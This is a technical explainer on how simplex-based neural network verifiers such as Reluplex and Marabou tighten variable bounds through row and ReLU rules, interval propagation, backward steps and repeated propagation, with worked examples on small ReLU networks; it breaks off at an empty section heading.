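# Bound tightening and deduction in simplex-based neural network verifiers

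## What a verification query is and why bounds on neurons matter

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network never produces a forbidden output on any input from a specified set, or finding an input on which it does. The set is usually a continuous region with infinitely many points, so testing can only sample it. To cover the whole set, a verifier works from the network's equations.

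The networks covered here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For hidden neuron i, b_i is the value before the ReLU (the pre-activation), and y_i = max(0, b_i) is the value after it (the post-activation).

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of bad outputs. The verifier must determine whether any allowed input produces a bad output. If one does, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the desired property holds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns the correct answer.

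*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied queries of this kind to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Each network takes as input five measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, scores five possible advisories, and recommends the one with the lowest score. It should never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. In the query that checks this, the allowed inputs are the encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and the bad outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. The answer was UNSAT for all 42 networks tested.

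Reluplex, the verifier that gave that answer, and its successor Marabou are based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Both search through the possible on/off states of the ReLUs. They also perform bound tightening, which means deducing a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on a variable without excluding any solution. Tight bounds can greatly reduce the search.

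### From network to constraints

The max is the only nonlinear operation in a ReLU network. Katz and colleagues isolate it by giving each neuron two variables, written here as b_i and y_i. The variable b_i appears in the equation linking the neuron to the previous layer, y_i appears in the equations of the next layer, and a separate ReLU constraint y_i = max(0, b_i) relates the two. The query then consists of a set of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of ReLU constraints.

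The property fits the same format. A range of allowed inputs gives bounds on the input variables. A comparison between two outputs, say z1 ≤ z2, becomes the equation d = z1 − z2, where d is a new variable with the bound d ≤ 0. A bias can be written as a variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal.

More recent encodings add one more variable per neuron. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) defines this variable as a_i = y_i − b_i and gives it a lower bound of 0. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so the addition excludes no solutions. It also reduces the computation the search needs, as explained below.

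One small network will serve as the example throughout. It has a single input x between −0.2 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output z:

- b1 = x
- b2 = −x
- z = y1 + y2

The query is whether z can be at least 1.1. When x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So z is the absolute value of x, its true range is [0, 1], and the answer is UNSAT. But a verifier starts with only the three equations, the two ReLU constraints, the definitions of a1 and a2, and these bounds.

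| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.2 | 1 |
| b1, b2 | −∞ | ∞ |
| y1, y2 | 0 | ∞ |
| a1, a2 | 0 | ∞ |
| z | 1.1 | ∞ |

The last row encodes the bad outputs. The verifier assumes that z is at least 1.1 and looks for values of the other variables that fit.

### The tableau and the pivot

The simplex method stores the equations in a tableau. Each row writes one variable, a basic variable, as a linear combination of the non-basic variables. A possible tableau for the example has x, y1 and y2 as its non-basic variables:

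- b1 = x
- b2 = −x
- z = y1 + y2
- a1 = y1 − x
- a2 = y2 + x

The method also keeps a current value for every variable, initially 0. It can change the non-basic values directly, and the rows then determine the basic ones. In the example, z starts at 0, which is below its lower bound of 1.1. Since z is basic, the solver must first pivot, swapping z with a non-basic variable in the same row whose bounds let it change in the direction needed. If it picks y1, the row becomes y1 = z − y2, and substituting this into the row for a1 gives a1 = z − y2 − x. The solver can then set z to 1.1, which raises y1 and a1 to 1.1. If no non-basic variable in the row could change in the direction needed, the linear constraints would have no solution, and the solver would return UNSAT.

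A pivot changes the equations in the tableau but not their solutions. This matters for bound tightening because some methods derive bounds from individual rows. For example, pivoting b1 with x in the original tableau produces the row b2 = −b1, which directly relates the two hidden neurons. No single row did this before the pivot.

After the pivot on z, every value in the example lies within its bounds and every equation holds, with y1, a1 and z at 1.1 and the rest at 0. But these values violate the first ReLU constraint, which requires y1 = 0 when b1 = 0. The linear part of the query allows them because it only requires y1 to be at least 0 and at least b1.

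### Phases, case splits and the search tree

A ReLU has two linear phases. It is active when b ≥ 0, with y = b, and inactive when b ≤ 0, with y = 0. Given bounds l ≤ b ≤ u, the neuron must be active if l ≥ 0 and inactive if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, both phases remain possible and the neuron is unfixed. Once every neuron has a fixed phase, the query is linear and the simplex method can decide it.

For an unfixed neuron, the solver can perform a case split, trying the two phases as separate subproblems. The variable a_i lets it express each phase with two new bounds, b_i ≥ 0 and a_i ≤ 0 for the active phase, and b_i ≤ 0 and y_i ≤ 0 for the inactive one. Neither phase adds an equation, so the solver does not have to rebuild the tableau. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) found that using bounds instead of equations cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than 50%.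 Any bound-tightening method can also deduce further bounds from the ones a split introduces.

Repeated splitting produces a search tree. The root is the original query, and each node is a search state, given by the case splits made so far and the current bounds. Isac and colleagues describe what happens at a node:

1. The solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, the node is UNSAT and its branch closes.
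2. If it finds such values and they also satisfy every ReLU constraint, the whole query is SAT and the search ends.
3. Otherwise the solver splits on some ReLU and repeats the process on both subproblems.

The original query is UNSAT exactly when all the leaves are. Most current verifiers combine some version of this scheme with bound computations at each node, an approach usually called branch and bound (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*).

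With n unfixed ReLUs, the tree can have up to 2^n leaves, which is 4 for the example and about 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unfixed. Growth like this is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false terms to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if any of the three terms is 1 and 0 if none is. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the sum of these outputs over all the clauses can equal the number of clauses. (Further ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for every verification query would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does that.

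Case splits slow solvers in practice too. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three of them in about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones that needed no case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It splits lazily. When a pair (b_i, y_i) violates its ReLU constraint, Reluplex first tries to repair the values by further updates and pivots, and it splits on that neuron only after five such attempts.

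The order of splits also matters. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network in which splitting one neuron first avoids a further split that would be needed after starting with the other. The choice of neuron depends on which phases are still possible and how far each bound lies from zero, and bound tightening supplies both.

### What a tighter bound does

Tighter bounds help most directly by fixing a neuron's phase. If the solver can raise l to 0 or lower u to 0, the neuron needs no case split anywhere below the current node, and the maximum number of leaves below that node halves. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two hidden neurons and three inputs between 0 and 1. One neuron has pre-activation 2x2 + x3, which cannot be negative, so it is always active. The solver then splits only on the other neuron, and the tree has two leaves instead of a possible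 four.

Such gains can compound, because each fixed phase turns a ReLU constraint into a linear one, from which further bounds may follow. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs eliminated all the rest. For their ten main properties, the reported depth of nested splits ranged from 21 to 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. They did not run the same queries without tightening, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the bounds and how much from lazy splitting.

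A tighter bound can also help when it fixes nothing. For an unfixed neuron, many methods replace the ReLU constraint by a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that every true pair (b, y) satisfies and some false pairs satisfy too. The tightest linear relaxation of a single unfixed ReLU is the triangle relaxation:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ b, y ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The third constraint is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), so it depends on both bounds. For a neuron with l = −4 and u = 4, the true output at b = 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows y to be as large as 2. If l rises to −1, the neuron is still unfixed, but the largest y allowed at b = 0 drops to 0.8 and the area of the triangle falls from 8 to 2. The relaxation then allows fewer false pairs, so the bounds computed from it for later layers can improve. Planet, a verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, uses this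 relaxation, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes it as tighter than the one in Reluplex.

Finally, if the solver deduces a lower bound on a variable that exceeds its upper bound, the current search state has no solution and the branch closes, however many neurons are still unfixed. At the root, this settles the whole query as UNSAT. Deeper in the tree, the solver undoes one or more splits. Katz and colleagues describe a solver that is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction caused by the fifth. It can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits immediately, since none of them contributed to the contradiction.

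In the example network, the query sets the lower bound z ≥ 1.1. Any method that proves an upper bound on z below 1.1 therefore answers the query without case splits, but an upper bound of 1.1 or more is not enough to answer it.

### Reluplex, Marabou and Marabou 2.0

The tools differ mainly in how much of the network a deduction can draw on. Reluplex (2017) deduced bounds from one constraint at a time, a single equation or a single ReLU. Marabou (2019) kept those deductions and added reasoning over the network as a whole, at first by expressing the bounds of each hidden neuron in terms of the inputs. Marabou 2.0 (2024) goes further in this direction, and it also replaced the Reluplex search procedure by default with one named DeepSoI, which looks for values that minimize the total violation of the ReLU constraints. Wu and colleagues list seven network-level analyses in the tool:

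- interval bound propagation
- symbolic bound propagation
- DeepPoly/CROWN analysis
- LP-based bound tightening
- forward-backward analysis
- MILP-based bound tightening
- iterative propagation

LP stands for linear program, and MILP for mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be integers. By default, Marabou runs DeepPoly, which carries linear bounds through the layers. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) still gives DeepPoly as the default.

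## Bounds from a single equation or a single ReLU

The simplest way to tighten bounds is to use one constraint at a time. If a solver has bounds on all but one of the variables in an equation, it can calculate bounds on the remaining one by arithmetic. A ReLU constraint lets the solver derive bounds on the output y from bounds on the input b, and often bounds on b from bounds on y.

### The rule for an equation

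Each variable x has a current lower bound l(x) and upper bound u(x). A tableau row has the form x_i = Σ T_ij x_j, where x_i is the basic variable, the sum runs over the non-basic variables x_j, and T_ij is the coefficient of x_j. Within these bounds, the sum is largest when each x_j is at u(x_j) if T_ij is positive and at l(x_j) if T_ij is negative.

Katz and colleagues turn this into two rules for Reluplex, named deriveUpperBound and deriveLowerBound:

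- u(x_i) := Σ T_ij u(x_j) over the positive coefficients + Σ T_ij l(x_j) over the negative ones
- l(x_i) := Σ T_ij l(x_j) over the positive coefficients + Σ T_ij u(x_j) over the negative ones

The solver updates a bound only if the new one is tighter. Neither rule uses the variables' current values, so the solver can apply either rule at any point in the search.

In the example network, x lies between −0.2 and 1, and the neurons b1 and b2 start with infinite bounds. The row b1 = x gives b1 the same interval as x. The row b2 = −x has coefficient −1, so the upper bound of x gives b2 a lower bound of −1 · 1 = −1, and the lower bound of x gives b2 an upper bound of −1 · (−0.2) = 0.2.

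The row z = y1 + y2 gives no upper bound on z yet, because y1 and y2 still have infinite upper bounds. The solver first has to use the ReLU constraints to derive finite upper bounds for both.

### The rules for a ReLU

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists five rules for a ReLU constraint y = max(0, b). In addition, y ≥ 0 always holds.

| Known bound | New bound | Reason |
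|---|---|---|
| l(b) > 0 | y ≥ l(b) | the neuron is active, so y = b |
| u(b) > 0 | y ≤ u(b) | y is either b or 0 |
| u(b) ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0 | the neuron is inactive |
| l(y) > 0 | b ≥ l(y) | only an active neuron has a positive output |
| any u(y) | b ≤ u(y) | b never exceeds y |

In Marabou, each ReLU constraint is an object with a method called getEntailedTightenings, which returns any tighter bounds that follow from the current ones. For instance, given b ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7, it returns y ≤ 5. Bounds on y can also tighten bounds on b. In an example from Isac and colleagues, both variables start with an upper bound of 7. If the solver lowers the bound on y to 5, the bound on b also drops to 5.

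The table has no rule for deriving a lower bound on b from the bounds on y when y can be 0. No such rule is possible, because b = −1 and b = −1000 both give y = 0. For a single ReLU, the five rules and y ≥ 0 give the tightest intervals for b and y that contain every pair that satisfies the ReLU and the starting bounds.

Bounds on y can also fix a phase. If l(y) is positive, the neuron must be active, and if u(y) is 0, it must be inactive.

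### Phases as bounds on auxiliary variables

The auxiliary variable a_i = y_i − b_i lets the solver use bounds alone to express both case splits and the phases it deduces. When the solver proves a neuron active, it sets u(a_i) to 0, and the existing equation then forces y_i = b_i.

The variable a is 0 for an active neuron and −b for an inactive one, so a = max(0, −b). This is itself a ReLU, so the same rules apply, and for an unfixed neuron they give 0 ≤ a ≤ −l(b). In the example, this means a1 ≤ 0.2 and a2 ≤ 1. Applying the row rule to a1 = y1 − x, with y1 ≤ 1 and x ≥ −0.2, gives only a1 ≤ 1.2, because the rule treats y1 and x as unrelated.

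An upper bound on a can also exclude combinations of b and y that their separate bounds allow. Since a = y − b, the bound a ≤ −l means y ≤ b − l. For a neuron with l = −4 and u = 4, the separate bounds allow y = 4 when b = −3, but this inequality reduces the maximum to 1. The triangle relaxation is tighter, with a maximum of 0.5 at b = −3, but it needs an additional inequality for each unfixed neuron, whereas the bound on a uses an equation already in the tableau.

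### Forward interval propagation

The best-known use of these rules is to apply them in the order of the layers:

1. Start with the bounds on the inputs.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, apply the row rule to the equation that defines b.
3. Apply the ReLU rules, which give y the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).
4. Continue with the next layer until the output.

This method is called interval propagation, interval bound propagation or interval arithmetic. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) places it among the methods that need the least computation, and places methods that solve optimization problems for each neuron among those that need the most.

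For the example network, the pass goes as follows.

| Variable | Definition | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | x | [−0.2, 1] |
| b2 | −x | [−1, 0.2] |
| y1 | max(0, b1) | [0, 1] |
| y2 | max(0, b2) | [0, 0.2] |
| z | y1 + y2 | [0, 1.2] |

The true maximum of z is 1, but the forward pass gives an upper bound of 1.2, which does not rule out z ≥ 1.1.

The excess of 0.2 comes from the last row. For y1 to reach 1, x must be 1, and for y2 to reach 0.2, x must be −0.2. When the pass reaches z, it has only an interval for each neuron and no record that y1 and y2 both depend on x, so it adds two maxima that occur at different inputs.

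Such an error can easily lead to an unnecessary case split. Suppose the network had another layer containing a neuron with pre-activation z − 1.1. This pre-activation never actually exceeds −0.1, so the neuron is always inactive. However, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.1, which does not rule out the active phase.

When every input has its own independent interval, the pre-activation bounds in the first hidden layer are exact, because each input appears only once in each equation. Errors can begin in the second layer, where the terms of a sum may share inputs. From there they tend to grow. By the row rule, the width of a neuron's interval is

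u(b_i) − l(b_i) = Σ |w_ij| (u(y_j) − l(y_j))

where w_ij is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. Every term adds to the width, and terms of opposite sign never cancel. Take a layer with 50 inputs whose intervals are equally wide, and let every weight be 0.1 or −0.1. The new intervals are then 50 · 0.1 = 5 times as wide. Over five such layers the factor could reach 5^5 = 3,125. A ReLU can narrow an interval by cutting off its negative part, and it never widens one, so the growth in a real network may be much slower. But in deep networks with wide input ranges, many neurons are likely to stay unfixed under interval propagation even if their true phase never changes.

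### Using an equation in the other direction

An equation can give bounds on any of its variables. The row z = y1 + y2 can also be written as y1 = z − y2 or y2 = z − y1. In general, the solver can solve a row for any x_j with a non-zero coefficient:

x_j = (x_i − Σ T_ik x_k) / T_ij, with the sum over all k other than j

The verifier can then apply the same two rules to the result. This lets it use a bound on the output to tighten the bounds on earlier neurons, which forward propagation never does.

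In the example, the interval bounds and the assumption z ≥ 1.1 together are enough to answer the query:

1. From y1 = z − y2, y1 is at least 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.
2. From y2 = z − y1, y2 is at least 1.1 − 1 = 0.1.
3. Both outputs are positive, so the ReLU rules give b1 ≥ 0.9 and b2 ≥ 0.1.
4. The equation b1 = x now requires x ≥ 0.9, while b2 = −x requires x ≤ −0.1.

These bounds contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT and the solver doesn't need to split. This argument depends on the output constraint. If the task were to maximize z with no assumption about the output, the solver would have no output constraint to propagate backward, and the upper bound would remain 1.2.

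*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) calls the two directions forward and backward bound propagation. It notes that earlier work on bounds for mixed-integer encodings concentrated on the forward direction because that work set bounds only on the inputs. When a problem also has output bounds, finding the best bounds on the hidden neurons requires backward propagation.

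A second small network, from Isac and colleagues, shows how a backward step can avoid case splits. Its inputs are x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], its hidden neurons have pre-activations b1 = x1 − x2 and b2 = −2y1, and its output equals y2. The query is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Isac and colleagues use it to illustrate a proof with case splits, and their search tree has two splits and three leaves. The rules above settle the query without splits. If the output is at least 0.25, then y2 ≥ 0.25 and so b2 ≥ 0.25, which is impossible because y1 is never negative and b2 = −2y1 is therefore at most 0.

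Backward steps give much weaker bounds when equations are longer. Suppose a neuron sums 50 values, each between 0 and 1, and the sum is known to be at least 40. Solving for one of the values gives a lower bound of 40 − 49 = −9, which is weaker than the existing bound of 0. The lower bound on the sum would have to exceed 49 to improve the bound on any single value. Backward steps work well in the example network partly because the output has only two terms.

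### Which equations to use

The equations so far have mostly been the ones that define the network. Pivoting produces others, which can imply bounds that the original equations do not.

Consider a third network with inputs v in [1, 2] and w in [0, 1], two hidden neurons and an output r:

- b3 = v + w
- b4 = v − w
- r = y3 + y4

The row rule gives b3 the interval [1, 3] and b4 the interval [0, 2]. Both neurons are always active, so y3 = b3 and y4 = b4, and r gets the interval [1, 5]. If no bound is given for the output, the solver cannot shrink any of these intervals, no matter how many times it goes through the equations in either direction.

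The auxiliary variables give y3 = a3 + v + w and y4 = a4 + v − w. Two pivots, which swap a3 with y3 and a4 with y4, substitute these into the row for r:

r = a3 + a4 + 2v

The input w has cancelled out. Both neurons are active, so a3 and a4 are 0, and the row rule now gives r its exact range, [2, 4].

But a pivot can also make a row less useful. In the running example, swapping a1 with y1 turns z = y1 + y2 into z = a1 + x + y2. The upper bounds of a1, x and y2 are 0.2, 1 and 0.2, so this row gives z ≤ 1.4, which is looser than the 1.2 from the original equation. The solver keeps the tighter bound, so bounds never loosen, but the work of examining that row is wasted.

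In matrix form, the original equations are A V = 0, where V lists all the variables. The columns of A for the basic variables form a square matrix B, called the basis. The product B⁻¹A gives the current tableau, once each row is rearranged to put its basic variable on the left. Each tableau row is a weighted sum of the original equations, with weights from the corresponding row of B⁻¹. In the network from Isac and colleagues, with both neurons active, combining three equations gives the row b2 = −2x1 + 2x2. Since x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1, this row gives b2 ≤ −2 in one step, which contradicts the bound b2 ≥ 0 for an active neuron.

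A solver can take its rows from any of these:

- **The original matrix A.** Its equations never change during the search, and most of their coefficients are zero, because a neuron's equation involves only that neuron and the layer before it. The solver can use them without any further calculation.
- **The current tableau.** Each pivot works with one particular row, and the solver can use that row for bounds while it has it.
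- **The inverted basis.** From B⁻¹, the solver can compute all the other rows of the current tableau. The equations are the same as in a stored tableau, but the solver must pay for calculating them.

The simplex engine determines whether the current tableau is readily available. Reluplex used GLPK, an open-source LP solver, which Katz and colleagues modified so that they could tighten bounds using the tableau equations it computed. Marabou has its own engine, which uses the revised simplex method. This method stores the equations implicitly in matrix form instead of rewriting a full tableau at each pivot, so using every current row requires extra computation.

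Marabou applies the row rule both before and during the search. Wu and colleagues describe a preprocessing pass that goes through all the constraints of the query before the search starts. During the search, RowBoundTightener handles linear equations, including new ones that the simplex steps produce, and ConstraintBoundTightener handles the ReLUs. Forward interval propagation is a separate option among the network-level analyses.

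The documentation of *Marabou* recommends building the tool with Gurobi for the best running time. Gurobi then replaces the native simplex engine and does the pivoting, but Marabou can still use the original equations to tighten bounds.

Simplex detects that a set of linear constraints has no solution when it reaches a row where no non-basic variable can move to bring the basic variable within its bounds. Isac and colleagues prove that the row rule also gives a contradiction on such a row. Every non-basic variable is already at the bound that helps most, so the row's current value is exactly the bound that the rule would compute. If the linear constraints have no solution, some sequence of pivots leads to a pivoted row that proves it, but the original equations, taken one at a time, may not.

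### What the rules cost

For a row with k terms on the right, computing one bound takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, and computing both takes twice as many. A ReLU takes only a few comparisons. A full forward pass therefore uses two multiplications and about two additions per weight, roughly as much arithmetic as evaluating the network on two inputs.

With 50 ReLUs in each of its six hidden layers, an ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights:

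- 5 · 50 = 250 from the inputs to the first hidden layer
- 5 · 50 · 50 = 12,500 between the hidden layers
- 50 · 5 = 250 from the last hidden layer to the outputs

Interval propagation through the whole network takes about 26,000 multiplications. A modern processor does that in well under a millisecond.

Finding bounds for every variable in a row can take more computation if the solver solves the equation separately for each one. The equation for a neuron with 50 inputs contains 51 variables, so this takes 51 · 2 · 50 = 5,100 multiplications. Computing the largest and smallest possible totals once, then subtracting each variable's contribution to find the range of the rest, is much faster and needs only a few operations per variable. The general-purpose solver Z3 also avoids treating each variable separately. Its source file *bound analyzer on row* (Nachmanson and Bjorner, 2017) describes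 a single loop that pushes the sum down and up using the variables' bounds, and tries to bound individual variables as it goes.

Using rows from the current tableau takes more computation because pivoting tends to fill in their zero coefficients. With a variable a_i for every neuron, and leaving out biases, the ACAS Xu encoding has 910 variables and 605 equations, so the tableau has 605 rows and 305 non-basic columns. If every coefficient were non-zero, finding both bounds for all the basic variables would take about 369,000 multiplications, or 14 times as many as the forward pass. The rows must also be calculated, and inverting a 605-by-605 matrix without exploiting its zeros takes on the order of 605³, or about 220 million, operations. Solvers do exploit the zeros, which lowers the operation count, but the remaining work is still a reason not to recompute every row after every pivot.

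After each pivot, Reluplex tightens the bounds of the variable that has just become basic. It goes through all the tableau equations only once every few thousand pivots, because that takes more computation. Katz and colleagues note that simplex solvers often use bound tightening sparingly because of its overhead. They consider the overhead justified in Reluplex because a new bound may eliminate a ReLU from the search.

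Going through even the original equations repeatedly can take a solver significant time. In the first version of Marabou, the preprocessing pass over all constraints was sometimes a bottleneck. Wu and colleagues made this pass about 60 times faster in Marabou 2.0 by changing the data structure.

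## Repeating the rules: convergence, stopping and scheduling

A new bound can make a constraint worth using a second time. In the example network, forward propagation gives y1 ≤ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.2, and the query assumes z ≥ 1.1. From there, the solver can refute the query by using the row z = y1 + y2 twice:

1. Since z ≥ 1.1 and y2 ≤ 0.2, y1 must be at least 0.9.
2. Neuron 1 is therefore active, with b1 ≥ 0.9, and b1 = x gives x ≥ 0.9.
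3. The equation b2 = −x now gives b2 ≤ −0.9, so neuron 2 is inactive and y2 = 0.
4. With y2 = 0, the row for z requires y1 ≥ 1.1, which contradicts y1 ≤ 1.

The query is UNSAT, and the solver has made no case split. The refutation in the previous section used the row only once, because there the row also gave y2 ≥ 0.1. The row gives a positive lower bound on y2 only when the threshold on z is above 1, the largest value of y1. If the query required z ≥ 0.9 instead, the row would give y1 ≥ 0.7 and nothing new about y2. The solver would deduce x ≥ 0.7 and then y2 = 0, but it would have to use the row again to get y1 ≥ 0.9 and x ≥ 0.9. The counterexamples are exactly the inputs from 0.9 to 1, so the second use makes the interval for x exact.

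A solver that stops tightening bounds early still gives the right answer, because every bound it has deduced is valid, but it may need more splits. After the forward pass alone, the upper bound on z is 1.2, which doesn't rule out z ≥ 1.1, so the solver would have to split, say on neuron 1. In the active phase x ≥ 0, so y2 = 0 and z ≤ 1. In the inactive phase y1 = 0 and z ≤ 0.2. Both subproblems contradict z ≥ 1.1, but the solver has to open two search states to show this.

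### When repetition ends

Propagation saturates when another round changes no bound. If the solver only propagates forward, one pass in layer order is enough, because every interval is final before the next layer uses it. An ACAS Xu network has 13 stages of constraints: six layers of equations, six layers of ReLUs and the output equations. If the solver processed them from output to input, each pass would complete only one more stage, so it would need 13 passes to get the same bounds.

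Once the solver also works backward, tightening one variable's bound can lead, through several constraints, to tightening the same variable again, and this may go on forever. For example, if p and q are both between 0 and 1, with p = 0.9q and q = 0.9p, the only solution is p = q = 0. The first equation gives p ≤ 0.9, the second then gives q ≤ 0.81, the first then gives p ≤ 0.729, and so on. Each update multiplies the latest upper bound by 0.9. The bound first falls below 10⁻⁶ at update 132, and in exact arithmetic it never reaches 0.

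In *On feasibility based bounds tightening*, Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues (2012) analyze a general version of this example and describe such infinite sequences as far from rare. Such a sequence requires a cycle among the constraints, meaning a path that leaves a variable through one constraint and returns to it through another. Nearly every neural network has cycles. The running example has one because x feeds both hidden neurons and both feed z. Propagation still finishes there after a few steps, so a cycle alone does not make it run forever.

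A verification query can also contain the troublesome kind of cycle. Suppose two inputs between 0 and 1 each feed a separate hidden neuron with weight 1, so both neurons are always active. The neurons' outputs are y5 and y6, the network's outputs are 0.9y6 − y5 and 0.9y5 − y6, and we want to know whether both network outputs can be at least 0. The constraints require y5 ≤ 0.9y6 and y6 ≤ 0.9y5, so the bounds shrink just as they did for p and q.

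Propagation can also terminate but take many rounds. In the previous section's network, with v in [1, 2] and w in [0, 1], the output r is the sum of two always-active neurons, v + w and v − w, so it cannot exceed 4. If the query requires r to be at least 4.001, each round of forward and backward propagation raises the lower bound on w and lowers its upper bound by 0.001 each, so the bounds cross after about 500 rounds. With a threshold of 4.1, they would cross after about five. The pivoted row for r gives the contradiction in one step.

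Belotti and colleagues also show that propagation runs forever without reaching its limit if all the intervals start with positive width, at least one shrinks to a single point in the limit, and some solution lies strictly inside the starting intervals. Their proof assumes smooth operations, so it does not cover the ReLU. In the running example, the interval for y2 shrank from [0, 0.2] to the single value 0 in one step, because the ReLU sends every negative input to exactly 0.

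The order of the updates affects how long propagation takes but not the limit the intervals converge to, as long as the solver keeps returning to every rule. This is because a rule never widens an interval, and tighter starting bounds never lead to looser results. The limit is the largest set of intervals that no rule can tighten.

That limit need not be exact, as with the interval [1, 5] for r when the output is unconstrained. A complete verifier must therefore still search when propagation can tighten no more bounds and has found no contradiction.

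### Finding the limit with a linear program

An LP that maximizes p subject to the two equations returns 0 at once, avoiding the endless shrinking of p and q. Belotti and colleagues show that, when all constraints are linear, a single LP can compute the bounds that propagation converges to for all variables.

The unknowns in their program are the bounds themselves. It looks for the widest intervals that no rule can tighten. For p and q, with both lower bounds at 0, this means maximizing u(p) + u(q) subject to

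u(p) ≤ 0.9u(q), u(q) ≤ 0.9u(p), 0 ≤ u(p) ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u(q) ≤ 1

Together, the first two constraints require u(p) ≤ 0.81u(p), so u(p) can only be 0. The same construction works for longer equations. The sign of each coefficient determines in advance whether a rule uses a variable's lower or upper bound, so each rule is linear in the bounds. Solvers can handle LPs in polynomial time, so a slowly converging cycle does not slow this method the way it slows repeated application of the rules.

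The theorem requires a non-empty limit, meaning that propagation does not end in a contradiction. If the LP has no solution, neither do the original constraints. This happens for the query r ≥ 4.001, where the LP would require a lower bound on w that is at least 0.001 greater than itself. Solving one LP here replaces about 500 rounds of propagation. But the LP can miss contradictions that propagation finds. On 16 randomly generated infeasible problems, repeated propagation detected six and the LP detected five.

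To use this method on a ReLU network, a verifier would have to replace each unfixed ReLU with a linear relaxation. The LP only computes the limit of propagation, so it would not improve the interval [1, 5] for r. Solving separate LPs for each neuron's bounds can give tighter bounds but takes more computation.

Belotti and colleagues tested the idea in Couenne, an open-source solver for nonlinear problems with integer variables. The standard version ran up to five rounds of propagation at each node of its search tree. A second version solved the LP at every node instead. A hybrid ran up to three rounds at each node and, if the LP had helped at the root, also solved it at every fifth node. On the 415 problems that all versions solved within two hours, the standard version took about 72,100 seconds in total, the LP version about 50,100 and the hybrid about 44,900.

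On the mixed-integer linear problems, which are the closest to ReLU verification, the hybrid took 50% longer than the standard version, while the LP version took 23% less time. These were general benchmark problems rather than neural networks, so the figures show only that the LP can save more time than it takes.

According to a comment in the Couenne source code, published by COIN-OR, the LP should be solved only if propagation stopped because it reached its round limit, since the LP is otherwise unlikely to improve the bounds. This condition is sensible, but the line that would check it is commented out in that version of the file.

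### Tolerances and round limits

The simplest stopping rule is to continue until no bound changes, but cycles can prevent that from ever happening. Solvers therefore often stop, and treat the bounds as saturated, once a round changes no bound by more than a small tolerance.

For p and q, the effect of a tolerance depends heavily on the coefficient in the two equations. The table below assumes a solver that uses both equations in each round and stops when neither bound changes by more than 0.01. The true upper bound is 0 in every row.

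| Coefficient | Updates until a bound is below 10⁻⁶ | Updates before the tolerance stops the solver | Upper bound on p at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 132 | 32 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 72 | 0.490 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 2 | 0.999 |

With a coefficient of 0.999, the solver stops immediately, having barely tightened the bounds. A much smaller tolerance would allow more tightening, but the solver could then run for thousands of updates. Belotti and colleagues show that a tolerance guarantees termination, but that for any fixed number of rounds, some combination of problem and tolerance requires more.

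Small changes can also come just before large ones. On the query r ≥ 4.001, a tolerance of 0.01 stops the solver after two rounds, although further rounds would reach a contradiction. ReLUs can also cause sudden jumps. For example, a neuron may have an input b between −4 and 4 and an output y with a lower bound of 0. If the solver raises the lower bound on y to 0.001, the change is below the tolerance. But only an active neuron has a positive output, so the next use of the ReLU rule would raise the lower bound on b from −4 to 0.001 and fix the phase. A solver could avoid missing this deduction by always continuing when a lower bound becomes positive, however small the change.

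A limit on the number of rounds controls the amount of computation more directly. Five rounds are enough for the running example but would miss the contradiction in r ≥ 4.001. Some solvers also limit the total work they do on propagation. The bound-tightening loop that Shmuel and Katz added to Marabou has a replaceable stopping condition. The loop runs until that condition holds or the bounds contradict each other, and each round must return bounds at least as tight as the ones it started with.

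### Repetition with a solver inside the loop

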